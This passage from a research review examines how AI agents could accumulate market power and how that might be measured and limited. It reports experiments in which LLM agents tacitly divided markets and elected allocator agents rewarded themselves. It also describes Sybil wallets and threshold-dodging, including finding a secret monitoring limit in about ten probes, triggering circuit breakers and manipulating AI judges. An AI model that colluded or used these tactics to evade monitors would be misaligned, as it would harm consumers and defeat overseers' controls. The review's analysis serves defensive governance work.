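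This weakens the argument that free entry will erode a leader's advantage. The agents did not compare 300 sellers as easily as three, although software in principle can. A newcomer with a lower price gains nothing if buyers have already accepted another offer. The problem may be fixable, because when Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But whoever chose those matches would have a lot of influence over which sellers get the business.

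Sellers in the market couldn't reinvest their earnings, so it can't show whether a lead would grow. A lead could grow if speed costs money, because the fastest seller would earn the most and could buy faster processors. But the advantage comes from being first, so a slightly faster rival would take all of it, and this could happen within an afternoon.

### Two sellers that stopped competing

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to showing a small advantage turn into dominance. A later revision added newer models such as GPT-4.1. Two agents ran competing firms that could each make two products. In each of 50 rounds, they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, didn't know how many rounds there would be, and were told to maximise long-run profit. Each saw the results of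 the previous 15 rounds and kept notes for itself.

In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The model's equations imply that if the firms competed, each would sell about 64% of the product it made more cheaply, at a price of about 63. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of its lower-cost product. Consumers' gains from trade fell to about 73% of the competitive level.

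Neither firm went back to a product it had given up, although doing so could have raised its profit in the short run. When each firm is the sole seller of its own product and charges the most profitable price, 70, it makes 1,800 per round. By selling some of its rival's product as well, it could make another 200 in the next round, but its rival would lose 600 and might well retaliate. If both returned to ordinary competition, each would make only about 1,440 per round.

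Lin and colleagues think the agents understood this and held back to avoid retaliation, but the agents may just have stopped experimenting. Hadfield and Koh describe research on simpler pricing algorithms in which prices stay high because the algorithms explore too little, and fall when researchers force them to try other options. If an agent never tests its rival's market, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is avoiding retaliation or has stopped exploring.

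The agents divided the products in the same way even when the costs were 49 and 50, a difference of 2%, so it seems unlikely that each firm was just sensibly sticking to what it did best. With ordinary competition, the cheaper firm would have sold about 51.5% of the product. Instead, it took the whole market for that product, without having to grow richer first.

The arrangement didn't make either firm dominant overall, because each had one product and their positions were symmetrical. The simulation also allowed no new sellers, and a third one might have broken the arrangement. Each of the six models was paired only with copies of itself, and only some cut production enough to harm consumers. Hadfield and Koh do point to evidence of algorithmic collusion outside simulations, in Germany's petrol market, where pricing algorithms arrived in 2017.

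In the computing market, one agent might end up with all the image-sharpening customers and another with all the drug-screening customers, although neither would look unusually large in the market as a whole.

### Agents that decide who gets work

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) let agents compete for control over one another's opportunities, whereas in the other experiments the researchers decided what each agent could do. They put six identical agents in a simulated world for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little for every call to its language model, and dropped out when it ran out. Each day there were three hacking puzzles, which gave 14, 22 and 34 units to agents that solved them. Agents could also talk, vote and give each other energy.

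Zhang and Shang ran twelve worlds, each of which held elections for a leader. In six, the winner, called the allocator, decided who could attempt the puzzles. In the other six, the winner was a figurehead, and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Three worlds of each kind used GPT models and three used DeepSeek models.

The researchers measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the number of puzzles each agent had received and one for its energy. A Gini coefficient runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one agent has everything. Inequality was 0.085 higher on average in the worlds with an allocator (0.122 with GPT and 0.047 with DeepSeek). The *p*-value for the average difference was 0.025, which only just met the threshold the researchers had registered.

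Most of the increase in inequality came from energy, where the difference was 0.149. The number of puzzles each agent received was only slightly less equal than before, with a difference of 0.02. Allocators also gave themselves more of the work. But the longest time any agent went without a puzzle was 1.5 days shorter than under random assignment, and there were fewer days on which nobody received one. Elected allocators seem to have rewarded themselves while keeping the others involved, perhaps because they needed the others' votes.

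Energy was very scarce in these worlds. The agents solved only 62 puzzles in total and lasted about 11 of the 25 days on average. Agents that had dropped out counted as having no energy, so one solved puzzle or early exit could change the measure a lot.

The result also doesn't show a growing lead, because the inequality figure is an average over the 25 days. The gap could have widened, narrowed or stayed the same during that time. Another measure suggests that receiving work didn't lead to receiving more of it. On 26% of days, the allocator gave the puzzles to agents that had received fewer in the past than those it left out. It favoured agents that had already received more on only 13% of days.

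In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. On half of the days, the puzzles went to agents that were already ahead, and the longest exclusion averaged almost eight days. This is probably partly because all six agents survived to the end and kept competing for three puzzles a day. Agents still traded promises of work for votes and contested the elections, even though the energy they could earn was useless.

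## Can concentration be measured when identities are cheap?

Zhang and Shang could calculate inequality in their simulated worlds because they knew each world had six agents and could see what every agent held. On an open network, an observer sees only wallets and account names. One operator may control hundreds of them and can create more at almost no cost. The formulas for concentration are simple, but applying them requires knowing who controls what, and open networks don't provide that information.

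Researchers have partly reconstructed such lists for agent payments and for a social network of agents. They have caught some careless operators, but it isn't clear how many careful ones they missed.

### Three indices and what they miss

Suppose that *n* holders share a resource such as processor hours, and that *sᵢ* is the percentage belonging to holder *i*. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they assess mergers, adds up the squares of the shares:

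$$\text{HHI}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^2$$

Squaring gives large holders extra weight. The index runs from near 0, when there are many equal holders, to 10,000, when there is only one.

The Gini coefficient compares every holder with every other:

$$G=\frac{1}{200\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert s_i-s_j\rvert$$

For the Nakamoto coefficient, one lists the shares from largest to smallest and counts how many it takes to pass half:

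$$N=\min\{k:\;s_1+s_2+\dots+s_k>50\}$$

An HHI of 2,500 could mean four sellers with 25% of the market each, or one seller with 50% and thousands of tiny ones. The Gini coefficient measures inequality but not the number of sellers, so it is 0 both for two sellers with half the market each and for a million equal sellers. It also depends on who counts as a participant. Ten equal sellers have a Gini of 0, but if the directory also lists 90 sellers that have never sold anything, the Gini rises to 0.9. The Nakamoto coefficient is 1 whether the largest seller has 51% of the market or 99%.

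None of the three measures shows how much buyers depend on a particular seller. The HHI is 4,000 when one seller has 60% of sales and four rivals have 10% each, even if the rivals have enough idle processors to replace the largest seller. It is only 1,200 when one seller has 20% and eight others have 10% each, even if nobody can replace the seller with 20%.

### What false identities do to the figures

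If ten wallets with separate owners each hold 10% of the processor hours, the HHI is 10 × 10² = 1,000 and the Gini is 0. The Nakamoto coefficient is 6, because five wallets hold exactly half and a majority requires a sixth. But if one operator controls six of the ten wallets, there are only five holders, with 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

| Index | Ten separate owners | One operator with six wallets |
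|---|---|---|
| HHI | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.4 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 6 | 1 |

The public record looks the same in both cases.

The direction of the error is predictable for two of the indices. Merging two holders with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*, so if some wallets secretly share an owner, an HHI calculated from wallets is too low. In the same case, a Nakamoto coefficient calculated from wallets can be too high but not too low. For payments on Base, the coefficient fell from 112 to 3 when Ling and colleagues grouped the paying wallets by operator. The wallet figures therefore give a lower bound on the HHI and an upper bound on the Nakamoto coefficient, as long as no wallet holds the money of several independent owners. A company that pools its clients' funds in one wallet causes the opposite error.

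When identities are easy to create, the Gini coefficient is the least useful of the three measures because it can overstate or understate concentration. If ten owners have equal shares and one splits its share equally among ten wallets, the measured Gini rises from 0 to 0.43, although the owners' shares are still equal.

Reid and colleagues point out that a Sybil attacker can take over other people's agents instead of creating new accounts. Those agents have real owners and histories, so they would appear independent even in a perfect list of owners.

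### One and a half million agents, 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened on 28 January 2026, shows how misleading account numbers can be. Only AI agents were supposed to post there. Within days the site claimed to have 1.5 million of them, and by 5 February its count had passed 1.6 million, according to Fortune (2026). *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's report on its own investigation, says the site's database was open to anyone who looked up a key in its public code. The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple loop, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system at all.

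Reid and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that people fabricate identities. The figures show that the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of participants, but not that a few owners dominated Moltbook, because an average of 88 agents per owner is compatible with almost any distribution. If every owner had 88 agents, the HHI based on owners' shares of agents would be about 0.6. If one owner had a third of the agents, it would be at least 1,111. There may also have been fewer than 17,000 people, since one person can open several owner accounts.

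Even a complete list of owners wouldn't have shown who did what, because the exposed database contained the keys to every agent's account. Anyone who found it could have posted as any of them. Moltbook fixed the fault within hours, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people later got round the site's agent verification to run large spam campaigns.

Activity on Moltbook was far more concentrated than the number of accounts suggests. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of a sample of about 406,000. These accounts add roughly 300 points to the HHI for comments if they are counted separately, and about 1,050 if they are treated as having a single owner. Nearly all of their comments with a readable date were posted on 5 February, so the result also depends heavily on the period measured.

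Li also cites a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes, which would make them more unequally distributed than wealth in the United States. But somebody had posted working code on Moltbook that exploited a flaw in the voting system to send 50 votes at once. If others used it, the coefficient may reflect cheating as well as popularity.

### Working out which accounts belong together

Without a leaked database, investigators have to look for things that separate owners would be unlikely to share. On a blockchain, the most useful clue is usually the source of a wallet's first money, which Ling and colleagues used to group the wallets on Base. This method can go wrong when an exchange sends first deposits to thousands of customers, because an investigator who mistakes the exchange for the wallets' owner would group them all together. An owner who wants to hide can exploit this by funding every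 wallet through an exchange.

Timing can also connect accounts. On 877 occasions, at least two of Moltbook's four busiest commenters commented on the same post, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Li concludes that a single controller ran a script that went through the posts in order. However, he also found that the text of each account's comments varied more than an ordinary account's, which points away from a single controller. The timing seems to be better evidence here, because a language model can easily vary its wording. But a script can vary its timing just as easily, and a random delay of a few hours would have hidden the pattern.

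Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched nine days of Moltbook data for similar names, activity at the same times and duplicate text. They found at least one of these signs in 3,734 of 27,269 agents, or 13.7%. One group had 141 numbered versions of the same name. Another operation posted an identical message for creating a crypto token 2,411 times under 136 names.

The 13.7% isn't an estimate of how many agents had a hidden common owner, because a careful operator leaves none of these signs and unrelated agents may show some of them by accident. Li cites a separate analysis that found about a third of all messages on Moltbook were duplicates of popular templates, so two agents that post the same text may only be copying the same template.

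There doesn't seem to be an established error rate for linking AI agents to their owners. To calculate one, researchers would need to compare a method's results with a list of the true owners. Moltbook's database identified owners, at least by account, but Wiz had no permission to keep personal data and says it deleted everything it had accessed.

Even a very low error rate in linking wallets could distort measures of concentration. Ten thousand wallets make about 50 million pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 50 false links. Each false link can also merge two whole groups of wallets. If two separate groups each hold 30% of a market, one false link between them would make them count as a single holder with 60%, raising the HHI by 1,800 and lowering the Nakamoto coefficient to 1.

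Telling whether an agent or a person is behind an account's activity is a separate problem. Many Moltbook agents ran on software that activated them every few hours, so Li measured how regular each account's posting was. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which he takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he takes as a sign of human prompting. When the site went offline for 44 hours and reset everyone's keys, irregular posters made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours after it reopened, as one would expect if people were restarting their agents by hand.

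This support is encouraging but indirect, because a person can post on a timer and an agent that reacts to news will post irregularly without human prompting. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of the same site, argues more cautiously that public traces alone can't separate human prompting from agent autonomy.

### Identifiers and logs

Investigators would have to guess less if agents carried reliable identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three sources of information about how people use agents and who is responsible for them.

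An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a line in the header of a request the agent sends to a website. It might show only that an agent was involved, or it might identify which one. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could link to an "agent card", which could list the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and name its developer and user.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and doesn't have to store anything. It could flag an agent that makes a very large payment, uses a lot of computing power or runs many sub-agents. The company running the agent might then pause it until the user confirms the action, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. Some patterns, such as prices that always move together, appear only when the monitor compares several agents.

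Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, so investigators can reconstruct events later. They could be particularly useful for measuring accumulation. An owner might shut down an agent that has attracted attention and start another with the same memory and instructions. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping logs long after an agent stops running and combining the logs of agents that continue one another's work. A reviewer could then treat the original agent and its replacement as one holder.

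These measures work best when a company runs the agent as a service, because the company can see everything the agent receives and sends. Someone who runs an agent on their own machine can leave out the identifier and keep no logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites and hosting companies could require identifiers, though an agent might then imitate a human visitor.

By August 2026, the technical standards for agent credentials were fairly mature. Reid and colleagues say that an agent can carry a credential that others can check without a central database. But there is no issuer that everyone trusts. They compare the missing role to that of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that made secure web connections near-universal by certifying websites automatically and for free. Nobody does this for agents. It is also hard to cancel a credential when its issuer isn't in touch with everyone who might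 check it.

An identifier can show that the same agent sent two messages, but not that two agents have different owners. That requires tracing each credential to a person or firm. Tomašev and colleagues would apply their rule about verified owners even to agents that other agents create. Reid and colleagues describe "proof of personhood", which would limit each person to one root credential. Existing checks of this kind rely on identity documents, phone numbers or bank cards, and are hard to extend to a whole open network. An operator could also pay other people to lend their credentials.

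At least one early trial, cited by Chan and colleagues, has monitored agents in real time, but its purpose was to catch unsafe actions. No one has yet tested whether identifiers and logs would reveal who is accumulating resources.

If an agent shops, books travel and answers messages for someone, a full record of its activity is close to a full record of that person's life. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, warns that the site's data could expose the people behind the agents. Moltbook's open database had already exposed 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to other services. Any database that links agents to their owners would be an obvious target for thieves.

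Chan and colleagues recommend giving each reviewer only the detail they need. That might be totals for a whole market, records without names, or a named record only after an independent adjudicator has approved the request. As a precedent for limited collection, they cite the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, which collects identifying information on traders who deal above a certain amount and uses it to add up each trader's positions across accounts and brokers. A concentration index needs this same grouping, and the CFTC achieves it without identifying small traders. But the CFTC has legal power over brokers. On a permissionless network, a large trader could avoid reporting by keeping every wallet below the threshold.

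### A monitoring system, step by step

Tomašev and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of agents' transactions, their dependence on one another and their use of computing power. They give few details, but a weekly check on the computing market could work like this:

1. Collect the records. These would include payments from the ledger, offers and ratings from the seller directory, and hours delivered, as far as sellers report them.
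2. Group the identities by controller. The system would start with declared owners, then add links based on funding, timing and behaviour, and note how strong each link is.
3. Compute the indicators separately for each resource, such as processor hours, money, ratings and payments relayed.
4. Compare the results with a baseline, such as the same market in earlier weeks and similar markets in the same week.
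5. Pass anomalies to a reviewer, together with the records and links behind them.

The records will be incomplete. Some blockchains hide the amount of a payment and the parties to it. Two agents can trade a thousand times and settle the balance in one payment, or skip payment by swapping processor hours for data. If the monitor can see 70% of all sales and the largest visible seller has 20% of the total, that seller's true share could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Some kinds of control also involve no payment, as when one company's shopping agent steers a thousand independent buyers to the same seller.

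Doubtful links are also a reason to report a range instead of a single figure. Suppose good evidence connects three of the ten equal wallets, and weaker evidence connects another three to them. The HHI is 1,600 with only the well-supported links and 4,000 with all of them. A reviewer who saw only one of these figures could easily underestimate or overestimate the concentration.

A baseline needs a reasonably busy and settled market. If a market has only six sales a week, one large order can double the index. A weekly check would also be too slow for something like the flood of comments on Moltbook, which was almost entirely over in a day.

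The hardest part is telling domination from honest success. An agent that wins customers by halving its price raises the HHI just as much as one that buys up all the spare hours to keep them from its rivals. Other signs could help a reviewer tell the two apart. If a seller's share is growing while prices fall and total output rises, its customers are probably better off, but there is more reason to worry if it is buying hours and leaving them idle.

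Most alarms may still be false, because few operators will be trying to take over. Suppose ten of 10,000 operators are trying to corner the market. If the system catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the reviewer receives about 109 cases, of which only nine are real. That is manageable if honest sellers who are flagged only have to answer a few questions. It would be much worse if every alarm automatically froze the seller's account.

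A company could run a system like this for a marketplace it owns. Reid and colleagues say that the infrastructure for applying such measures in open environments doesn't exist, and it isn't obvious who would build it.

### Watching how agents deal with one another

Shares can miss an agent that has little wealth but occupies an important position, or a group whose members are all small. An interaction graph might reveal both. Each agent is a point in the graph, and a line connects two agents if they trade, exchange messages or otherwise influence each other.

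The simplest way to find a central agent is to count its lines. A better measure for this purpose is betweenness, which counts how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$B(v)=\sum_{s,t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

The sum covers every pair of other agents, *s* and *t*. The bottom of the fraction is the number of shortest routes between them, and the top is the number of those that pass through *v*. Suppose 50 buyers and 50 sellers form two separate networks, connected only by a broker that deals with one member of each. The broker has two lines, but every route between the 2,500 pairs of buyers and sellers goes through it.

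A high score doesn't prove that the broker has power, since other brokers may be ready to replace it. An observer can't tell from the graph alone whether such replacements exist, because it shows only who currently deals with whom.

Tomašev and colleagues would find groups by looking for sets of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together, which they think could become an "intelligence core". A simple measure is density, the fraction of possible links between agents that exist. Li built a graph of 22,620 Moltbook agents, linking one agent to another if it had commented on the other's post. The graph had 68,207 links, or about one in every 7,500 possible. Twenty agents with half of all possible links among themselves would be over 3,700 times as dense. But small groups are nearly always denser than a large network, so it would be fairer to compare them with other groups of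 twenty.

Moltbook showed little sign of such cores in its early weeks. Only about 1% of the links in Li's graph ran in both directions, and Zhang and colleagues, who counted differently, found that 4.1% of interacting pairs were reciprocal. Li also found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came from comments on new posts, and only 0.8% from one agent mentioning another. This is weak evidence about agents that work together for money, because a forum gives its members little reason to form lasting partnerships.

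Tomašev and colleagues would worry most about a sudden jump in what a group can do, especially if its resources and coordination grow at the same time. In the computing market, a group that had only sharpened images might start winning contracts for complete environmental surveys in the same month that it doubled its number of processors. A new AI model could explain the jump, but then unrelated groups should improve too, so an observer would compare the group with the rest of the market. The observer would also need to know how difficult the jobs were, but a public ledger shows only what they cost.

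Identities that are easy to create also interfere with these methods. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that techniques from human social networks would need adapting, because agents can be copied, deleted and restarted, or can act through proxies. If a group of agents changed all its wallets every week, a year of close cooperation would look like 52 short-lived groups. One operator trading between its own wallets would look like a dense and stable community. Most x402 payments moved within clusters of linked wallets, so a search for dense groups there would probably find many circular payments before it found any collective intelligence.

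Reid and colleagues cite laboratory work by Riedl in which AI agents prompted to think about one another's actions settled into stable roles that nobody had assigned. Such groups could be used to test a detector. But so far researchers have mainly used interaction graphs to describe populations of agents, and there is no good evidence that the graphs can identify a group that is gaining power.

### Agents that stay just under the threshold

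A seller who knows that a review begins at 25% of the market can stop at 24.9%. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this with any fixed threshold, for instance by spreading out their transactions so that no burst is large enough to attract attention. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people, or agents, start aiming at it. An agent could learn to stay below a threshold just by finding that crossing it leads to worse results for it, without understanding why the threshold exists.

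One proposal is to use indicators that change over time and to keep the trigger conditions secret, as financial auditors do. This would probably stop the simplest evasion, but an agent may be able to find a secret limit by testing it with disposable wallets. If the limit is between 1 and 1,000 payments a minute, an agent that always tries the middle of the remaining range can find it in about ten attempts, if it can tell when it has set off an alarm. The monitor could move the limit or delay its reaction. A secret limit on market share would be harder to test, since the agent would have to win the share first.

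Keeping the rules secret is also difficult on a network without an owner, because anyone can read the code of a smart contract on a public blockchain. Somebody would have to keep the rules elsewhere, and everyone else would have to trust that person not to sell them or use them selectively. An honest seller that the system flagged would have trouble challenging a rule it couldn't see.

A public rule with random reviews might avoid some of these problems. For example, each wallet's weekly chance of review could be half its market share. An operator with 24% of the market in one wallet would have a 12% chance of review in any week and a 96% chance over six months, and it would gain nothing from learning the rule. Splitting the money equally among 24 wallets would only lower the weekly chance that at least one was reviewed to about 11%. But the reviewer would then see a wallet with 1% of the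 market and would still have to find the other 23.

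## Which limits on accumulation work, and how can they be evaded?

Even if a reviewer finds all 24 wallets and concludes that one operator has 24% of the computing market, something still has to stop the operator from growing further. *Distributional AGI Safety* has the fullest list of possible limits. Tomašev and colleagues propose quotas, taxes, deposits and automatic halts to keep any agent, coordinator, owner or group from gathering an outsized share of power and computing capacity. Their proposals are for a market where entry is controlled and the legal owner of every agent is known, and they acknowledge that many of the measures still need developing in practice.

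One recommendation is to use several measures at once, so that one catches what another misses. This works if the measures fail for unrelated reasons. In an open environment, many would fail together because each limit applies to a wallet, and the owner can open another. Limits on holdings have this weakness. Charging for each action or requiring a deposit for each job mostly avoids it, but does less to prevent accumulation.

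### Caps and quotas

A smart contract that sells processor hours could reject any order that would take a buyer above a tenth of the day's supply. The check requires only the number of hours the buyer has bought that day and the number for sale. But a buyer can still get 60% of the supply by buying a tenth through each of six wallets, because the contract treats each wallet as a separate buyer.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose quotas that apply only when a monitor detects warning signs, such as a group monopolising computing power, an agent creating new agents unusually fast, or a sudden jump in success on test tasks. The market would then quarantine the agents involved and strictly limit their resources. This spares ordinary agents, but an owner who has spread money across unlinked wallets would lose the use of only the wallets the monitor has found.

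Caps can also waste resources. If each buyer is limited to 10% of a day's hours and only six buyers turn up, 40% of the hours go unsold, even if one of the six has a good use for them.

*Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, a 2018 paper on proof-of-stake blockchains, describes a gentler cap, under which a pool's reward rises with the coins its members delegate to it, but only up to a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1% of all coins, a pool with 2% earns no more than one with 1%, so its members get roughly half as much per coin and have a reason to leave.

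The operator can respond by opening a second pool. To discourage this, the version on the Cardano blockchain pays a bonus for coins that the operator puts up personally, and an operator with ten pools has to divide those coins among them. *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024) reports that the scheme has run there since July 2020, and that the bonus is meant to stop a party with few coins from controlling most of the pools. The bonus does much less to stop a rich party, which can put plenty of its own coins into every pool.

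### Fees that rise with holdings

A market could make large holdings expensive instead of forbidding them. For example, it could charge each wallet a fee in dollars equal to the square of the number of units it holds. A wallet with 10 units would pay $100 and a wallet with 60 would pay $3,600, so six times the holdings would cost 36 times as much. But the owner of the 60 units could cut the total fee to $600 by splitting them across six wallets of 10 units, or to $60 by using sixty wallets of one unit each.

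Every fee that rises faster than holdings has this flaw. Write *F*(*h*) for the fee on *h* units. An owner gains nothing by splitting a holding into parts *a* and *b* only if

$$F(a)+F(b)\geq F(a+b).$$

Two owners save nothing by merging their holdings only if the fee on the combined holding is at least the sum of their separate fees. If splitting never saves money either, the two amounts must always be equal, so every unit is charged the same fee. Such a fee takes the same percentage from everyone and leaves their shares unchanged.

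The same goes for the rewards that blockchains pay to miners. Only payment in proportion to computing power removes both the reason to split and the reason to merge, as Kwon and colleagues also found. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves this for rules that hand out the whole reward, never charge miners and treat them all alike. If rewards are proportional to the square of computing power, for example, splitting doesn't pay but merging does. Among three miners with 20, 10 and 10 units, the two small ones together receive a third of the reward, but they would receive half if they merged.

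Even the proportional rule fails to deter pooling if miners dislike risk and a lottery decides who gets each reward, because a pool gives them a steadier income. Chen and colleagues show that paying every miner an exact fraction of each reward removes this motive. Paying miners this way is one of the few measures against concentration that doesn't require anyone to know who owns what, but miners might still join pools to avoid the cost of running a node.

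A progressive fee works as intended only if the market can add up everything that one controller holds. Linking only some of the wallets still recovers part of the fee. If the monitor links four of the six wallets, the controller pays 40² + 2 × 10² = $1,800, half of the intended $3,600.

The market could also charge for each wallet, but this tends to make small owners pay more per unit than large ones. Suppose every wallet costs $25 on top of the squared fee. The owner of 60 units then pays least by splitting them into 12 wallets of five units, which cost $600 in total, or $10 a unit. A newcomer with a single unit pays $26. A flat charge isn't a Sybil cost in Kwon and colleagues' sense, because 12 separate owners would pay just as much in total for the same wallets.

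### Taxes on what agents do

A tax on harm to others avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what an agent does. Tomašev and colleagues would tax actions that use disproportionate computing power, pollute shared information or raise the risk of a wider failure. In the computing market, the tax might be 20 cents for every hour a buyer reserves but doesn't use. A hoarder with 5,000 unused hours would owe $1,000, whether it kept them in one wallet or fifty.

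A charge on idle processors works only if idleness can be detected, and a hoarder could hide it by running pointless calculations. The charge also has to reflect the harm. Twenty cents is too low if hoarding lets the owner raise prices by a dollar, but it may be too high for a firm that sensibly keeps spare hours for emergencies.

Some harm comes only from the total that one owner holds. Fifty unrelated firms that each keep 100 spare hours are being careful, but a single owner that keeps all 5,000 may be trying to corner the market. A tax that distinguished between these cases would again have to identify the owner.

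Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a very small tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. Agents can haggle and probe for weaknesses on an enormous scale because doing so costs almost nothing. With a tax of a tenth of a cent per message, an agent would owe $1,000 for sending a million messages, and splitting them among many wallets wouldn't reduce the total.

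Such a tax would also burden small honest trades. A one-cent tax would have taken 18% of the average x402 payment on Base in August 2026. Agents could avoid some of the tax by settling many trades in one payment, or all of it by moving to another network. Tomašev and colleagues concede that such taxes have risks and downsides.

### Deposits that agents can lose

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to post bonds for high-stakes jobs, with the bonds held in a smart contract. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the agent's bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

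Suppose a seller could gain $500 by delivering fake results, would keep that money even if caught, and has a 50% chance of being caught. A $1,000 bond makes the expected loss equal to the gain, so a larger one should deter a seller that cares only about money. Splitting jobs across wallets doesn't weaken this limit, because every job needs its own bond. An owner with a hundred jobs has to post a hundred bonds, however many wallets it uses.

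The main problem is deciding who has misbehaved. A smart contract can confirm that a file arrived, but not that an image is properly sharpened, so an AI judge has to pass or fail the work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate such judges, and they want independent bodies to supply and strictly test them. Honest sellers also pay for a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of honest jobs, a seller who posts a $1,000 bond loses an average of $10 per job, half the price of the $20 image job.

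Deposits also do little to limit accumulation, because buying a lot of processor hours at the posted price isn't misconduct. The market could make agents forfeit a deposit for exceeding a quota, but enforcing the quota would require knowing which wallets to count together.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges sometimes halt trading when prices move too fast, and Tomašev and colleagues want similar circuit breakers for agents. A breaker might respond to a sharp rise in transactions, a group taking an unusual share of a resource, or agents producing new tools unusually quickly.

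The market would respond in tiers. If a wallet's purchases of processor hours suddenly rose tenfold, the market might first charge that wallet higher fees. If the surge continued, it could limit how many orders the wallet, or everyone in that part of the market, could place each minute. In the worst case, it would halt all non-essential activity until somebody had worked out what was happening. It could also turn off particularly risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

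A circuit breaker that reacts to the speed of growth won't catch slow growth. An agent that took nine years to go from 10% to 90% of the market might never grow unusually fast in any one week. A trigger based on market share could catch it, but only if the agent kept its holdings in wallets that the monitor could link.

Agents might also trigger a circuit breaker on purpose. If a surge of orders makes the market suspend new purchases from processor owners, a reseller with 10,000 processor hours in stock could cause the surge by placing orders from disposable wallets, then raise its price for customers who can't wait.

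A halt also has to stop work that an agent has delegated to others. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market track these subtasks so that overseers can stop them, and restart them safely if the alarm was false. A circuit breaker in one market's smart contract can't stop agents from trading elsewhere. Even where a halt works, the dominant agent still has all its processors when trading resumes, so the halt only gives people time to decide what to do about them.

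### An algorithm that makes agents take turns

*Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019) designs a quota system and simulates part of it. Many agents want to use a few identical resources, and only one agent can use each resource at a time. The agents don't communicate, but they all see the same repeating signal, such as the time of day. The signal has enough values for every agent to get one turn per cycle. In the simulations, an agent scored 1 for using a resource alone, 0 for staying away and −1 for colliding with another agent.

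Take four agents that share two processors, with a morning slot and an afternoon slot each day. Each agent starts with a random plan for each slot, which is to use processor 1, use processor 2 or stay away. The agents then follow two rules:

1. If two agents collide, each gives up its claim to that slot with a fixed probability. This is the courtesy in the title.
2. An agent that stays away checks one processor at random. If nobody is using it, the agent claims that slot from the next day on.

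After some days, each agent has one half-day slot and the collisions stop. But a selfish agent could refuse to give way, and the others would eventually back off, leaving it with its processor all day. Danassis and Faltings argue that agents can't reach an outcome that is both efficient and fair while such bullying is possible. They therefore add a monitoring authority to each resource, which records successful uses and helps enforce a quota of one slot per agent per cycle.

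The monitors can do this with an artificial currency. Suppose each agent receives 100 tokens and a slot also costs 100. An agent that uses processor 1 in the morning pays 100 tokens and gets 99 back, so it can't afford an afternoon slot. At the end of the day the price falls to 99, so the agent can afford one slot the next day. An agent that collides gets all 100 tokens back and can try again.

An agent that wants two processors at the same moment has to save its tokens until the price has halved, which takes 69 days in this example. The monitors can lengthen the wait by taking a smaller commission, or prevent agents from saving for that long by replacing the currency from time to time. An agent can still save up turns, though it averages only one slot a day. If it skips one day, it has 100 tokens when the price is 99. It can then pay for the morning, get 98.01 tokens back and have 99.01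 left, just enough for the afternoon.

In the simulations, Danassis and Faltings compared courtesy with several general-purpose algorithms that learn by trial and error. With 16 agents and four resources, the courteous agents reached full use of the resources more than 100 times as fast as the others approached their best level, which was always below 100%. With 256 agents and 16 resources, the courteous agents all had equal access, while under one of the other algorithms access was as unequal as if 16 agents had everything. The largest simulations had 16,384 agents.

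Equal access was partly built into the simulations, because the agents were programmed to stop after one successful use per cycle. The simulations therefore didn't test the currency or how a bully would affect the system. Danassis and Faltings do prove that an agent can gain very little by breaking the convention, provided the monitors enforce the quota and the agent is patient enough. When agents valued each later step 1% less than the one before, their average score was about 45 with four agents but −23 with 256, because so many collided before they settled down. An agent that never took part would have scored 0.

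Several assumptions would fail in an open environment:

- Every agent receives the same number of tokens. An owner with six wallets would receive six grants and could use six slots per cycle.
- Every resource has a monitor that the agents accept. On a permissionless network, somebody would have to run the monitors and persuade strangers to trust them.
- The resources are identical and a fair outcome gives everyone the same amount. Real processors differ, and an agent with a huge job gets no more time than one with almost nothing to do.
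- Someone can punish cheats. The currency doesn't physically lock a processor, so Danassis and Faltings still need penalties, such as refusing to serve the cheat or denying access to everybody.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Language-model agents might respond to a limit quite differently from simple programs. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI*, using a version of the simulated market where two agents had each taken over one product without being told to collude.

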